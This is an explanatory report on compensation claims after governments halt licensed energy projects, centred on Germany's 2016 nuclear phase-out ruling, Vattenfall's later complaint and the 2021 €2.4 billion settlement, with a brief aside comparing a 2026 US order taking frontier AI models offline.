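# Compensation claims after governments halt licensed energy projects

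## How a halted project becomes a claim for money

A compensation claim over a halted energy project is a demand for money from a state that has stopped something it had earlier allowed. The claimant typically owns a power station, a pipeline or an oil field. It obtained licences, spent heavily in reliance on them, and then lost the right to operate, often for reasons of safety or climate policy that had little to do with its own conduct. A halt is any state act that has this effect, whatever its legal form. States do not owe compensation for every halt, and what they owe depends a good deal on which court or tribunal can hear the case, so the cost of the same halt may range from nothing to a large sum.

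People now ask the same questions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a June 2026 US order took two such models offline. Like power plant owners, frontier AI developers have invested heavily in assets that lose much of their value once the state forbids their use.

### What a licence gives, and how a state ends it

The law forbids anyone to run a reactor or drill under the seabed without a licence, which allows one operator to do so at one site and on stated conditions. The licence's value lies mostly in what the holder builds because of it, and courts may treat the licence and the plant differently. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) that a public-law licence is not generally property, although the constitution protects the plant and the owner's use of it.

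The most direct way for a government to halt a project is to revoke its permit. President Joe Biden did this in 2021 to Keystone XL, a pipeline meant to carry Canadian crude oil into the United States, and its owner, TC Energy, filed a treaty claim. Because a revocation applies to one named permit holder, that holder can easily allege that the state singled it out.

A project that needs several permits in sequence can also be halted when the government refuses a later one. An oil company may get permission to explore, find oil, and then be refused the production concession, without which the find is worthless. This happened to the British company Rockhopper after Italy banned drilling near its coast. A company in this position has spent money without ever holding the last right it needed, and much of the later argument is about that missing right.

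A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, but it can become permanent. Germany's environment ministry gave notice of one for nuclear power on 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and a permanent law replaced it within months. The date of the notice later mattered in the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

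A dated ban forbids an activity from a fixed day, which gives the owner some years to earn back the investment. The Netherlands decided to end coal-fired power by 2030, and the German companies RWE and Uniper brought treaty claims against the country, according to the *European Energy Disputes Update* from the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. A phase-out law also gives owners time, but it covers a whole industry and regulates the remaining operation in more detail. Germany's 2002 law gave each nuclear plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate before closing. A 2011 amendment added fixed closing dates, and the utilities went to court over them.

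### Four routes

The German utilities used the constitutional complaint. Anyone who alleges that a public authority has violated their fundamental rights can lodge one with the Federal Constitutional Court. According to the court's *Information sheet*, a company that objects to a permit decision must first exhaust its remedies in the ordinary courts. It can challenge a statute directly only if the statute affects it individually, presently and directly, and it must do so within one year of the statute's entry into force. Companies that the German state controls cannot lodge a complaint. The court made an exception for Vattenfall, which the Swedish state ultimately owns, because the company would otherwise have had no protection against a German statute.

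Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can void a law or reverse a decision, but it cannot award damages. If a complaint leads to compensation, the money comes through a new law, which parliament may be slow to write. The court's 2016 judgment set a deadline of June 2018 for new provisions on the nuclear phase-out. More than two years after that deadline, the court announced in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the legislature had still not done what the judgment required.

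An owner in the United States can sue for money directly under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. When the government condemns land for a road, it starts the case and in effect admits that it owes something, but after a halt the owner has to start the case and prove that a taking happened. Since the government has usually neither seized nor occupied anything, the owner must argue that the regulation is so burdensome that the government has to pay for it, which lawyers call a regulatory taking. The Supreme Court accepted that idea in 1922, in a dispute over a Pennsylvania statute against coal mining beneath houses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) traces the tests developed since.

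Takings claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 belong exclusively to the Court of Federal Claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Of Federal Claims Litigation*. Compensation is usually what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The court generally cannot order the government to lift the halt, so an owner who wants that must sue separately in a federal district court. That court can set aside unlawful agency action but, as the law firm MSLaw explains, cannot award damages. Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid this division by presenting a money dispute as a request for an injunction. Sisk, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, describes a series of decisions in which the appeals court sent such claims back to the Court of Federal Claims.

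A claimant suing for breach of contract does not have to prove a taking, but must show that it had an agreement with the state, such as an offshore lease or a concession, and that the halt broke it. The Court of Federal Claims also hears these cases against the US government, and money is again the normal remedy, as LSU Law's *The Tucker Act* explains. Oil companies sued for breach after a 1990 act of Congress delayed exploration on leases they had bought in waters off North Carolina, and the Supreme Court ordered the government to return their money. An owner with only a licence usually cannot sue for breach of contract, because a licence gives permission without an exchange of promises.

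Foreign owners can also use investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues the host state before arbitrators, normally under a treaty between the host and the investor's home state. ICSID, the World Bank body that administers many of these cases, counts more than 3,300 international agreements that provide for such arbitration. A domestic company cannot use these agreements, even if it owns an identical plant. An investor who wins receives money, but the halt normally stays in force.

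Investors in these cases rely mainly on two treaty promises. One concerns expropriation, a state's taking of an investment. UNCTAD's *Expropriation*, a handbook from the United Nations body for trade and development, defines direct expropriation as a forced transfer of title or an outright seizure. Indirect expropriation leaves the owner with the title but deprives it of all or nearly all of the investment. A halt that amounts to expropriation is almost always the indirect kind. (German constitutional law uses the word more narrowly and requires that the state or a third party acquire the property.) Under the police powers doctrine, however, a state owes no compensation for genuine, non-discriminatory regulation in the interest of health, safety or the environment, even when an investor loses heavily by it.

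The other promise is fair and equitable treatment. Most treaties do not define it, so tribunals have had to work out what it covers. UNCTAD's *Fair and Equitable Treatment* finds that they have converged on five elements: governments must not act with manifest arbitrariness, deny justice, engage in targeted discrimination or treat investors abusively, and they must respect the legitimate expectations they create through specific assurances or measures designed to attract investment. Investors can win without having lost nearly everything, which is one reason they rely on this promise more than any other and win with it more often.

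### How an ICSID case runs

ICSID had registered 1,085 cases by the end of 2025, according to the law firm Aceris Law. Most of the procedure comes from a 1965 treaty, the ICSID Convention, whose text appears in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* (1965).

A state that has joined the ICSID Convention must still consent in writing before a dispute can go to arbitration. It usually does so years in advance, in an investment treaty that makes a standing offer to investors from the other country. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim, and after that neither side can withdraw its consent alone. Consent to ICSID arbitration also excludes other remedies unless the parties have stated otherwise, although a state may require investors to try the local courts first as a condition of its consent.

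ICSID's Secretary-General registers the request unless the dispute is manifestly outside the centre's jurisdiction. Registration takes about three weeks on average, according to ICSID's *Overview of an Arbitration*. Each side then names an arbitrator, and the two sides agree on a president. If they have not filled all the seats within 90 days, either side can ask ICSID to appoint the remaining arbitrators.

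The tribunal itself first decides whether it may hear the case. The dispute must arise directly out of an investment, and the claimant must have the nationality of another member state. A locally incorporated company qualifies only if it is under foreign control and the parties have agreed to treat it as foreign. The treaty must also cover the investment at the relevant time. The tribunal can rule on objections to its jurisdiction at the outset or together with the merits. If it upholds one that covers the whole claim, the case ends without a ruling on whether the halt was lawful.

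At the merits stage, the arbitrators decide whether the state broke a treaty promise. If it did, they set the damages, sometimes in a separate phase with its own experts and hearings. They rule by majority and must give reasons.

Neither side can appeal the award. The losing side has 120 days to ask for annulment, which cancels the award for a serious procedural defect, and a new three-person committee considers the request. The convention allows five grounds: an improperly constituted tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, corruption, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, and a failure to state reasons. A mere mistake about the law or the facts is not a ground for annulment. Annulment therefore does not decide who was right, and either party can take the dispute to a new tribunal.

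An award that survives any challenge binds the state, and every member country must enforce the award's money obligations as if they came from a final judgment of its own courts. But the convention doesn't change each country's rules on the immunity of state property from execution, so a creditor with a valid award may still have to find assets that a court will let it seize.

### The questions an estimator asks

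Anyone judging a claim, or guessing what a planned halt will cost, can work through six steps. UNCTAD offers a similar sequence for indirect expropriation alone and warns against applying it mechanically. The warning is fair because the steps overlap. Following the order still saves work, because the early questions need only documents, and a "no" to one of them may remove the need for the economists required later.

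The estimator lists the owner's land, plant, licences, contracts and pending applications, and checks that each right existed under the host state's own law. If the owner had only the hope of a permit, a takings suit probably ends here, and claims by other routes are limited to what the state had promised about that permit. How large the loss looks also depends on how the investment is defined. Losing one permit looks like a total loss if the permit is the investment, but a modest one if the investment is a company with ten other plants. UNCTAD suggests asking whether the right could have earned money independently of the rest of the business.

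*Who can sue, and where?* The estimator has to check whether each company in the ownership chain can sue in each forum, because ruling out one combination does not rule out the others. In the German nuclear dispute, Vattenfall's German subsidiaries went to the constitutional court, while the Swedish parent and others brought an ICSID case, filed in 2012 according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*.

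*Was the halt a taking or ordinary regulation?* For treaty claims, UNCTAD would ask whether the loss was near-total and permanent, whether the public purpose was genuine, whether the state followed due process without discriminating, whether anyone profited from the measure, and whether the harm was manifestly out of proportion to the aim. Two of its examples show how much the evidence for the halt can matter. In *Tecmed v. Mexico*, the authorities refused to renew a hazardous-waste landfill's permit although the operator's breaches did not threaten public health, and the tribunal found an expropriation. In *Methanex v. USA*, California had banned a gasoline additive based on a university report that had gone through public hearings and peer review. The tribunal took that as evidence of serious science, and the claim failed. If the halt was ordinary regulation, the expropriation or takings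 claim fails, but claims for unfair treatment or breach of contract can still proceed.

The strength of a claim depends partly on what the state had promised. A signed lease supports a claim better than a minister's speech, and a written assurance to one investor supports it better than a general statute that any later parliament can amend. Tribunals also expect investors to have looked into the political risk before they invested. An investor who has no contract with the state cannot claim for breach of contract. A claim for unfair treatment is weaker without any assurance, but it can still succeed if the halt was arbitrary or discriminatory.

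Compensation also depends on how much the owner lost. The award is lower, though the claim survives, if the plant had already earned back its cost, if cheap competition was about to force it to close anyway, or if the land and equipment can be sold. The largest disagreements are about future profits, because an award limited to money already spent can be a small fraction of one that includes decades of expected income.

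Many disputes never reach a ruling on damages. Vattenfall's ICSID case, for example, ended in a settlement before the tribunal decided whether Germany was liable. Other claimants win but then face annulment proceedings or a state that refuses to pay.

Few of these answers are certain in advance, so an estimator works with probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provable loss is 100 million, that the tribunal has a 60% chance of having jurisdiction, and that the investor would then have a 50% chance of winning. The expected award is 30 million, before legal costs and any discount for difficulty collecting. If the same owner is also suing under a contract for the same loss, the estimator should not add the two results, because the owner can recover that loss only once. Similarly, UNCTAD notes that in a single case, a state that has broken two treaty promises generally owes no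 more than if it had broken one.

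## What the operator owned in the German nuclear ruling of 2016

*Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit* (Wehrmann 2016), citing the German press, reports that utilities were demanding roughly €19 billion over the 2011 nuclear phase-out before the ruling. On the day of the ruling, the director of the think tank Agora Energiewende estimated that they could expect €1 billion to €2 billion at most. Most of that drop comes from the first step in estimating compensation, which is establishing what the owner held. The utilities believed they held an average of twelve extra years of operation per plant. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could take those years back without compensation, but could not do the same with an older, smaller promise.

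### Three laws in nine years

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, an operator ran its reactor on a licence with no end date. If the authorities revoked the licence, the state generally owed the operator financial compensation. By the late 1990s, nuclear plants supplied 30 to 35% of Germany's electricity. The government elected in 1998 wanted to end nuclear power and negotiated with the utilities partly to avoid lawsuits over compensation.

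The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, set out the resulting bargain in the full German text of its judgment, *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016). The negotiators assumed that a plant would recover its cost and earn a reasonable profit if it ran for 32 years. They calculated each plant's electricity allowance by multiplying the part of those 32 years that remained on 1 January 2000 by a yearly reference output. The reference output was the plant's average output in its five best years of the 1990s, plus 5.5%.

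Krümmel, a plant near Hamburg, had started up in March 1984, so it had a little over 16 years left. Its allowance was 158,220 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 9,700 GWh for each remaining year. The court later used 10,000 GWh as the average yearly output of one plant.

Parliament wrote the deal into law in April 2002. A plant lost its right to generate once it had used up its allowance, but the law set no closing dates, so a plant that stood idle for a year kept its unused allowance. Owners could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones and, under certain conditions, from newer plants to older ones.

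RWE's plant at Mülheim-Kärlich had run for only 13 months when a court struck down its first construction permit, and RWE sued the state of Rhineland-Palatinate for damages. As part of the bargain, RWE dropped the suit and withdrew its application for a new licence. In return, it received an allowance of 107,250 GWh, which it could generate only in other plants.

The government that took office after the 2009 election kept the phase-out in principle but wanted nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology". Late in 2010 parliament granted additional allowances, enough for about eight more years at plants that had started by 1980 and 14 at younger ones. The additions averaged 12 years and totalled 1.8 million GWh. In January 2011 the operators agreed to pay part of the extra profit into a public energy and climate fund.

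Within days of the Fukushima accident on 11 March 2011, the federal and state governments agreed to take the seven oldest plants off the grid for three months. A court in Hesse later held the orders against one site, Biblis, unlawful, but the moratorium was not part of the constitutional case. The permanent law took effect on 6 August. Parliament cancelled the 2010 allowances, kept those of 2002, and for the first time set a closing date for every plant. Eight plants immediately lost the right to generate electricity. The other nine had to close in stages between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022.

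The utilities challenged only the 2011 law, so the court measured their losses against a business that was already going to end under the 2002 law.

### The licence, the plant and the allowance

E.ON told the court that it owned its plants, its operating licences, its allowances, the right to use its nuclear fuel, and the business as a whole, each as separate property. It listed them separately because, if a licence or an allowance is property in its own right, a parliament that cancels it has taken an entire piece of property.

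The court held that the operator's sites and plants were protected as property, but its nuclear licences were not. Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects the ownership, possession and use of things, which covers the sites and plants. A right granted by the state counts as property only if the holder can dispose of it to some degree and acquired it largely through its own effort. Nuclear licences meet neither condition, because they are permissions to do something dangerous that the law otherwise forbids. E.ON had objected that its licences were tied to very large private investments. That is true, but the investments went into the plants, and the constitution protects them as part of the plants.

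The allowances were harder to classify. An owner could transfer one only to another German reactor, and it was worthless without a reactor to use it in, so the court declined to treat allowances as stand-alone property. But an allowance determined how much electricity a plant could still generate, and a plant that may not generate cannot earn anything. The court therefore protected the allowances as part of the owner's property in the plant. RWE's Mülheim-Kärlich allowance deserved more protection than the others because RWE had given up a claim for money to get it.

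Calling the whole enterprise a "business" did not add to what the operator owned, because the court held that this concept covers only the rights and goods a company already has, not its mere prospects of revenue and profit. A claimant before this court therefore starts from a weaker position than one who can ask for decades of lost income.

### Why it was not an expropriation

Whether the 2011 law expropriated the utilities mattered because the German state must pay when it expropriates, and the statute that authorises the expropriation must itself regulate the compensation. The 2011 law had no such clause, so if it had expropriated the utilities, it would have been unconstitutional for that reason alone.

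E.ON argued that losing a right is the same for the owner whether the state keeps the right or lets it lapse. That is hard to dispute from the owner's position, and the court conceded that its earlier decisions had not been uniform. It still kept to the narrow definition of expropriation, which requires the state or a third party to acquire the property. The closures did not meet that definition because nobody acquired anything when the reactors closed.

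The court's main reason was that parliament needs room to adjust property rights, and would have little if it had to pay compensation every time it removed one. Over the decades, the court had extended constitutional property protection to shares, copyrights, patents, social insurance entitlements and other rights. The court also pointed out that when a state removes property it doesn't want for itself, it usually does so because the property is causing a problem. Its examples included a ban on importing certain breeds of dog.

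That left a restriction on the use of property, which German lawyers call a determination of its content and limits. The state generally owes no compensation for such a restriction, but it must be proportionate, respect legitimate expectations, and treat comparable owners equally. If the restriction removes a specific property interest, the court applies the proportionality test more strictly and always considers whether the owner needs some settlement. The court then gives considerable weight to whether the owner is responsible for the reasons behind the restriction.

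Even here, compensation is the exception. Parliament should first try to reduce the burden through exemptions or transition periods. An owner cannot accept a disproportionate law and then claim compensation; it must challenge the law itself. Complaints against statutes must be filed within one year, so an owner that waits to see how large its losses become may miss the deadline.

### Why Fukushima was reason enough

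The utilities said parliament had contradicted itself. At the end of 2010 it had judged the known risk of German reactors acceptable for another twelve years on average. A few months later it reversed that judgment without learning anything new about the reactors.

They were largely right about the evidence. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of nuclear experts that advises the ministry, reported in May 2011 that events that could cause a tsunami like the one at Fukushima were practically impossible in Germany. It also found that the German plants had more robust power supplies than Fukushima. A government-appointed ethics commission recommended an exit within a decade, but acknowledged that the accident had changed how people perceived the risk, not the risk itself. The bill's sponsors in parliament spoke only of a "reassessment".

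The court accepted this account of the facts and still upheld the decision. Parliament may aim to end a residual risk sooner, even if its only reason is that it has become less willing to accept that risk. Closing reactors earlier serves life, health and the natural environment, which the state has a constitutional duty to protect. The law was suitable even though German residents would still face reactors just across the border, because a national law only has to reduce risk at home.

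The court warned that public fears must be weighed against the dangers that realistically underlie them. A mere wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden change of policy that would devalue protected investments. Nuclear power was a special case because an accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage. Whether to run such a risk is largely a political judgment and depends on whether the public accepts it. An event that only makes people more aware of the danger can therefore count as a reason for changing policy.

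The court also rejected the utilities' complaint that parliament had rushed the bill through without properly investigating the facts. It found that parliament has no separate constitutional duty to investigate or give reasons, as long as the law it passes is constitutional in substance.

The ruling strongly supports a government's power to halt a technology because of a rare but catastrophic risk. The court treated compensation for the owners' losses as a separate question, on which it reached three different results.

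### The extension that parliament could take back

The utilities received no money for by far their largest loss, the 1.8 million GWh that parliament had granted in 2010 and cancelled in 2011. This was nearly twice what then remained of the 2002 allowances.

Parliament granted the extension as a matter of energy and climate policy. The operators had not earned it or given up a claim in return, and it was not meant to correct an unconstitutionally short operating time. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that such a grant enjoys little protection. The operators also had no time to build their plans around the extension, because the moratorium came only about three months after its publication in December 2010. The court found that avoiding an average of twelve years of risk per plant clearly outweighed the operators' weak interest. In the German text of the ruling, it added that the result would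 have been the same if the 2010 allowances had been stand-alone property.

### The older allowances

The 2002 allowances, by contrast, compensated the owners for losing the right to run their plants indefinitely. In a law-journal comment on the ruling, Fehling and Overkamp (2017) likewise describe the bargain as meant to cover costs and leave a reasonable profit. The allowances therefore had the same full protection as the plants had before 2002. That protection did not depend on the operators having paid for everything themselves. The court held that decades of public subsidy could give parliament more discretion but did not devalue the owners' property.

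The court also classed the allowances as part of a transition rule, which parliament adopts to protect people who relied on the old law. Parliament may cut such a rule short only if it sees the risks differently than before and also expects serious harm to important public interests if the rule stays in place. The reassessment after Fukushima did not meet this standard, though it was enough under the much less strict one the court applied to the 2010 extension.

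The court next considered how much of the 2002 allowances the closing dates would leave unused. Plants that stayed open could probably use up their own, but the plants that closed in August 2011 and Mülheim-Kärlich together had 230,093 GWh left over. Their owners could transfer these allowances to plants that were still running, but those plants now had closing dates as well. The court received several forecasts, based on different assumptions about how heavily the remaining plants would run. The table gives the range across four of them, two from RWE and one each from the government and Greenpeace. E.ON and Vattenfall submitted figures close to RWE's.

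| | E.ON | EnBW | RWE | Vattenfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 allowance (GWh) | 1,158,850 | 579,140 | 698,974 | 154,466 |
| Left at the end of 2010 (GWh) | 354,203 | 211,115 | 190,789 | 70,274 |
| Forecast spare capacity (GWh) | 37,973 to 51,560 | 9,044 to 16,440 | none | none |
| Forecast unusable allowance (GWh) | none | none | 35,821 to 42,079 | 45,890 to 46,651 |
| Unusable share of the 2002 allowance | none | none | 5 to 6% | about 30% |
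| Unusable share of what was left at the end of 2010 | none | none | 19 to 22% | 65 to 66% |

The court did not need to choose between the forecasts because, even under the government's optimistic one, RWE and Vattenfall would be left with about four years or more of a typical plant's output that they could not generate.

In principle the two companies could have sold their surplus to E.ON and EnBW, but the court did not think they should have to. There were no other possible buyers, and E.ON alone accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the demand. On one of RWE's forecasts, the buyers could take about 47,600 GWh, while the sellers had about 88,700 GWh to sell. Buyers in that position can largely set the price, so the court counted only what each group could use in plants it wholly or partly owned.

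### Why the comparison with E.ON and EnBW mattered

Parliament must spread burdens on property equally among owners in essentially the same position, unless it has a good reason for treating them differently. The court found no such reason here, where two groups could use everything they had been promised, with capacity to spare, while their two competitors could not use all of theirs.

Vattenfall's shortfall came mostly from Krümmel, of which it owned half. Parliament had put this plant in the first group to close, although it had run for only 27.4 years. Every other plant came close to or exceeded the 32 years that the 2002 bargain assumed. During the proceedings the government cited safety, but it could not name a specific current defect. The court did not consider it sufficient that reactors of Krümmel's design had a statistically higher number of reportable events. The court also rejected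 the argument that Vattenfall had caused the shortfall itself through the plant's downtime, because the law had set no deadline before August 2011 and the operators had been entitled to take their time.

The Mülheim-Kärlich allowance had never been tied to a working plant, and RWE's other reactors could absorb only about half of what was left of it. Parliament knew this, or could have known it, when it set the closing dates.

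The comparison with competitors mattered more to RWE's claim than to Vattenfall's. Vattenfall could not use two-thirds of its remaining allowance, and a loss of that size weighed heavily by itself. RWE stood to lose only 5 to 6% of its original allowance, and the court said that the constitution guarantees owners the use of essentially all of what they were promised, not every gigawatt-hour. The court found RWE's loss unreasonable "at any rate" because of the considerable disadvantage against other companies. RWE might well have lost this point if no competitor had been able to use its full allowance.

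The court also held it against the state that a small adjustment would have been enough to treat the two companies fairly. Their unusable allowances amounted to about eight and a half years of one plant's output, out of about 262 such years allotted in 2002. Parliament could have solved the problem by rearranging the earlier closing dates, without changing the final exit date.

EnBW submitted a statement to the court but did not join the complaints. *Der Atomausstieg ist verfassungskonform und lässt an den Kohleausstieg denken* (2016), from the German solar energy society DGS, attributes this to EnBW's state ownership. That explanation fits the rule that companies controlled by the German state cannot lodge a constitutional complaint.

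### How a company owned by Sweden could sue

The Swedish state owned all of Vattenfall, so that rule could have blocked its claim. The court bars German state companies from claiming fundamental rights mainly because the state has to respect those rights and cannot also claim them against itself. This reason does not apply to Sweden, which has no duty to guarantee fundamental rights in Germany. A German public body can also defend its interests through channels inside the state, which Vattenfall did not have.

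Yet the court did not think this settled the matter, because constitutional property exists to protect private people, and there were none behind Vattenfall. The deciding factor was European Union law, which allows companies from one member state to set up business in another, including state-owned companies that operate for profit. Denying Vattenfall constitutional protection would have put it at a disadvantage against its competitors, and the court saw no public interest that would justify this.

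The court described the exception as available only in exceptional cases, to German companies that operate for profit and belong entirely to an EU member state. A company owned by a government outside the EU could not be confident that the exception would cover it.

### Money spent in reliance on the extension

The third result concerned frustrated investment, money spent in reliance on a legal position that the state then withdrew. The state could withdraw the extension of plant lifetimes without paying compensation, but some operators had spent money on their plants because of it. E.ON and RWE told the court about investments at Isar 1 and Unterweser. They also said that Biblis A would have closed in mid-2011 without further upgrades if parliament had not extended its life.

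The ruling protected the operators' spending but not the extension, because they had never earned the profit from twelve more years of electricity. They had, however, spent their own money because parliament had just announced a long-term policy. The court thought that they were entitled to feel encouraged by that policy and did not have to expect a reversal within the same parliamentary term. Parliament had to answer for the reliance it had created, however important its reasons for the reversal were.

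The protected period runs from 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, to the ministry's moratorium notice of 16 March 2011. (The Federal Constitutional Court's press release gives the starting point as 8 December 2010, the date of the Act, but the court's English text of the judgment gives the October vote.) Some complainants wanted an earlier start because the governing parties had announced the extension in their coalition agreement of October 2009 and introduced the bill in September 2010. The court refused because only a vote in parliament can create trust in a new law, even though a bill can destroy an owner's trust in the existing one. Anyone who invests before the vote does so at their own risk. Lawyers' disputes over whether the extension was constitutional did not affect the protection, since such disputes are common and only the court can decide them.

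The constitution does not protect every investment that a change in the law makes less profitable. In September 2016 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016) declined to hear biogas plant operators who objected to a change in their support scheme. Parliament wanted to stop favouring energy crops and to support the use of waste and residues, and the court found the burden on existing plants proportionate. The nuclear operators had a stronger claim because parliament had directly forbidden them to go on using their property.

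The utilities also had to bear several other costs. They listed fuel elements they could not use up, penalties for cancelling contracts, and longer waits after shutdown because so many plants would need storage casks at once. The court treated these as acceptable consequences of fixed closing dates. It also found that payments into the energy and climate fund were not frustrated investments, and left any refund to be settled under the fund contract.

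### Why nobody could collect twice

The court ruled that an owner who had invested to use its 2002 allowance, and then lost part of that allowance, could not be paid for both the investment and the lost allowance. Suppose a company replaced a turbine in 2008 to work through its allowance. If parliament later gives the company more time to generate, or pays it for the electricity it can no longer produce, the turbine has served its purpose, and paying for it separately would compensate the same loss twice. Owners were therefore due separate compensation only for investments made with a view to the 2010 extension, because they received nothing for losing the allowance that the extension had added.

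Even for the 2002 allowances, the court did not order parliament to pay. Parliament could let some of the companies' plants run longer, ensure that the companies could sell their surplus on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. Compensation had to be adequate but could be less than the full value of the lost electricity. The judgment gives the quantity of lost electricity fairly precisely in gigawatt-hours but does not set a price per gigawatt-hour, which Germany and the utilities later disputed for years.

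### Why the law stayed in force

The court found the 2011 law partly unconstitutional but left it in force. It declared the closing dates "incompatible" with the constitution, a milder finding than "void", and ordered that they continue to apply until parliament corrected the defects.

The court left the closing dates in force for two reasons. Parliament could repair the law in several ways, and the choice belonged to parliament. Striking out the dates would also have removed the core of the phase-out, which the court had just upheld, to fix less central faults. As a result, no reactor reopened. The order on legal costs roughly indicates how the judges saw the result: the state had to reimburse a third of the expenses of RWE and of the Vattenfall side, and a quarter of E.ON's. Wehrmann reported that the environment minister declared herself "very satisfied", while RWE welcomed that the court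 had partly agreed with it.

### What a transition law commits a legislature to

A legislature that phases out an industry often offers the owners a grace period in return for their cooperation. The German case suggests that it should draft this offer as carefully as a contract, because a later parliament may have to honour it or compensate the owners.

The promise became binding when parliament enacted it. In February 2002 the court had described a declaration annexed to the government's deal with the utilities as a typical political statement of intent, on which no sensible person would rely. That remark did not help the state in 2016, because it concerned only the annex and parliament had since put the allowances into a statute. The official explanation of the bill repeated the government's guarantee of undisturbed operation and praised the scheme for protecting the owners' reliance. The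 court quoted these passages against the state in its 2016 ruling.

The 2002 explanation also included a statement that parliament did not need to fix exact closing dates yet, which could have helped the government. The court read it as reserving, at most, the right to set dates later. It gave owners no warning that those dates might eliminate part of their allowances. A legislature that wants the freedom to set such dates would have to say so openly and explain what happens to any unused allowance, though owners would presumably ask for more in exchange.

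Promising companies a quantity of electricity also creates a risk that promising closing dates does not, because an allowance lasts until it is used. When parliament added closing dates in 2011, it needed to check whether each company had enough time left to use its remaining allowance. The figures were available from the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, and the shortfalls at RWE and Vattenfall were already foreseeable. A later date for Krümmel and some more time for RWE would have removed most of the state's exposure on this point.

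When a government reverses a recent grant that the owners did nothing to earn, the main cost is the money they have spent since receiving it, so early notice saves money. In 2011 the ministry's letter ended the period of protected reliance almost five months before the new law took effect.

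## How Germany reached a price with Vattenfall and the other utilities

Parliament missed the constitutional court's June 2018 deadline, and Germany and the utilities did not agree on a price for the lost allowances until 2021. They negotiated the price because no court had set one. By then, one law had failed, Vattenfall had won a second constitutional complaint, and six other proceedings were pending.

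### The 2018 amendment

In July 2018 parliament passed a law promising to pay the licence holders of Krümmel, Mülheim-Kärlich and Brunsbüttel for any part of their 2002 allowances that had not been used or transferred by the end of 2022. The *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the federal government's bill for the law that eventually replaced this one, describes the conditions. Licence holders had to prove that they had seriously tried until the end of 2022 to transfer their allowances to another company on adequate terms. Payment covered only half of the remaining allowance at Krümmel and two-thirds at Brunsbüttel, in line with Vattenfall's shares in the two plants. The other shares belonged to PreussenElektra, E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, which was not entitled to compensation. Licence holders could not apply for the money until 2023,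 according to parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2020).

This would save the federal budget money, since the state would not have to pay for any allowance that RWE or Vattenfall sold. But the court had already found that E.ON could largely set the price, and an owner that now held out for a higher price risked losing its claim against the state as well.

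Vattenfall and PreussenElektra agreed in 2019 on a price of €27.83 per megawatt-hour (MWh). In *Referentenentwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), its comments on the later bill, Vattenfall called this price far below full value and said the duty to sell had forced it to accept. PreussenElektra sued to get half of Krümmel's remaining allowance for free or, failing that, for €8.16 per MWh.

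### A law that never took effect

Payments to companies can count as state aid, which EU law generally forbids unless the European Commission approves it. Parliament therefore made the amendment take effect once the Commission approved it or communicated "in a binding manner" that it did not need approval. Germany contacted the Commission informally but never formally notified it. On 4 July 2018 the Commission's competition department replied that it saw no need for a notification. The environment ministry then announced in the official gazette that the binding communication had arrived and the law was in force.

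Vattenfall complained again and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) held that a letter from the Commission was not "binding", because it had no binding force under the Commission's own code of practice. The entire amendment had therefore never become law, including the part on frustrated investments, which Vattenfall had not challenged. The utilities had already spent two years bargaining and filing applications under it.

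Putting the same text into force properly would not have solved the problem. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a state may refuse compensation to an owner who refuses to sell on reasonable terms. But these owners could not know during the bargaining which terms they had to accept, so they had to either take a poor price or risk getting nothing.

The court also saw a risk that the state would cut Vattenfall's compensation twice. Suppose 100 GWh remained at Krümmel, all of it from Vattenfall's half because PreussenElektra had already used its own. The amendment would have paid for 50 GWh, and the money would have gone to the plant company, half of which PreussenElektra owned. Vattenfall could have received the value of only 25 GWh. The judges did not decide whether the law had this effect, because it was too vague on the point to be constitutional either way.

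### The price in the 2021 contract

The government announced a deal with all four utilities on 5 March 2021. It wanted their consent because it expected them to challenge any law it imposed. It also ruled out longer running times for individual reactors, which might have cost the budget less but would have delayed the end of nuclear power. The parties signed on 25 March, and the contract took effect with a new amendment on 31 October.

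| | For lost allowances (€ million) | For frustrated investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | none | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | none | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON/PreussenElektra | none | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The published contract, the Bundesregierung's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), sets a price of €33.22 per MWh for allowances that a company could not use in its own plants. RWE could not use 25,900 GWh (25.9 million MWh) of its Mülheim-Kärlich allowance, which at that price comes to €860.398 million. The forecasts before the court in 2016 had all put RWE's unusable allowance much higher, at 35,821 GWh or more.

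RWE's €860 million is before tax. The environment ministry reported to a parliamentary committee that the price was based on the after-tax profit the companies could have made (BMU 2021). The ministry assumed a 30% tax rate, which leaves €23.25 of each €33.22. RWE would therefore keep about €602 million, and the rest would return to public budgets. The companies cannot reclaim that tax or claim interest for the period since August 2011.

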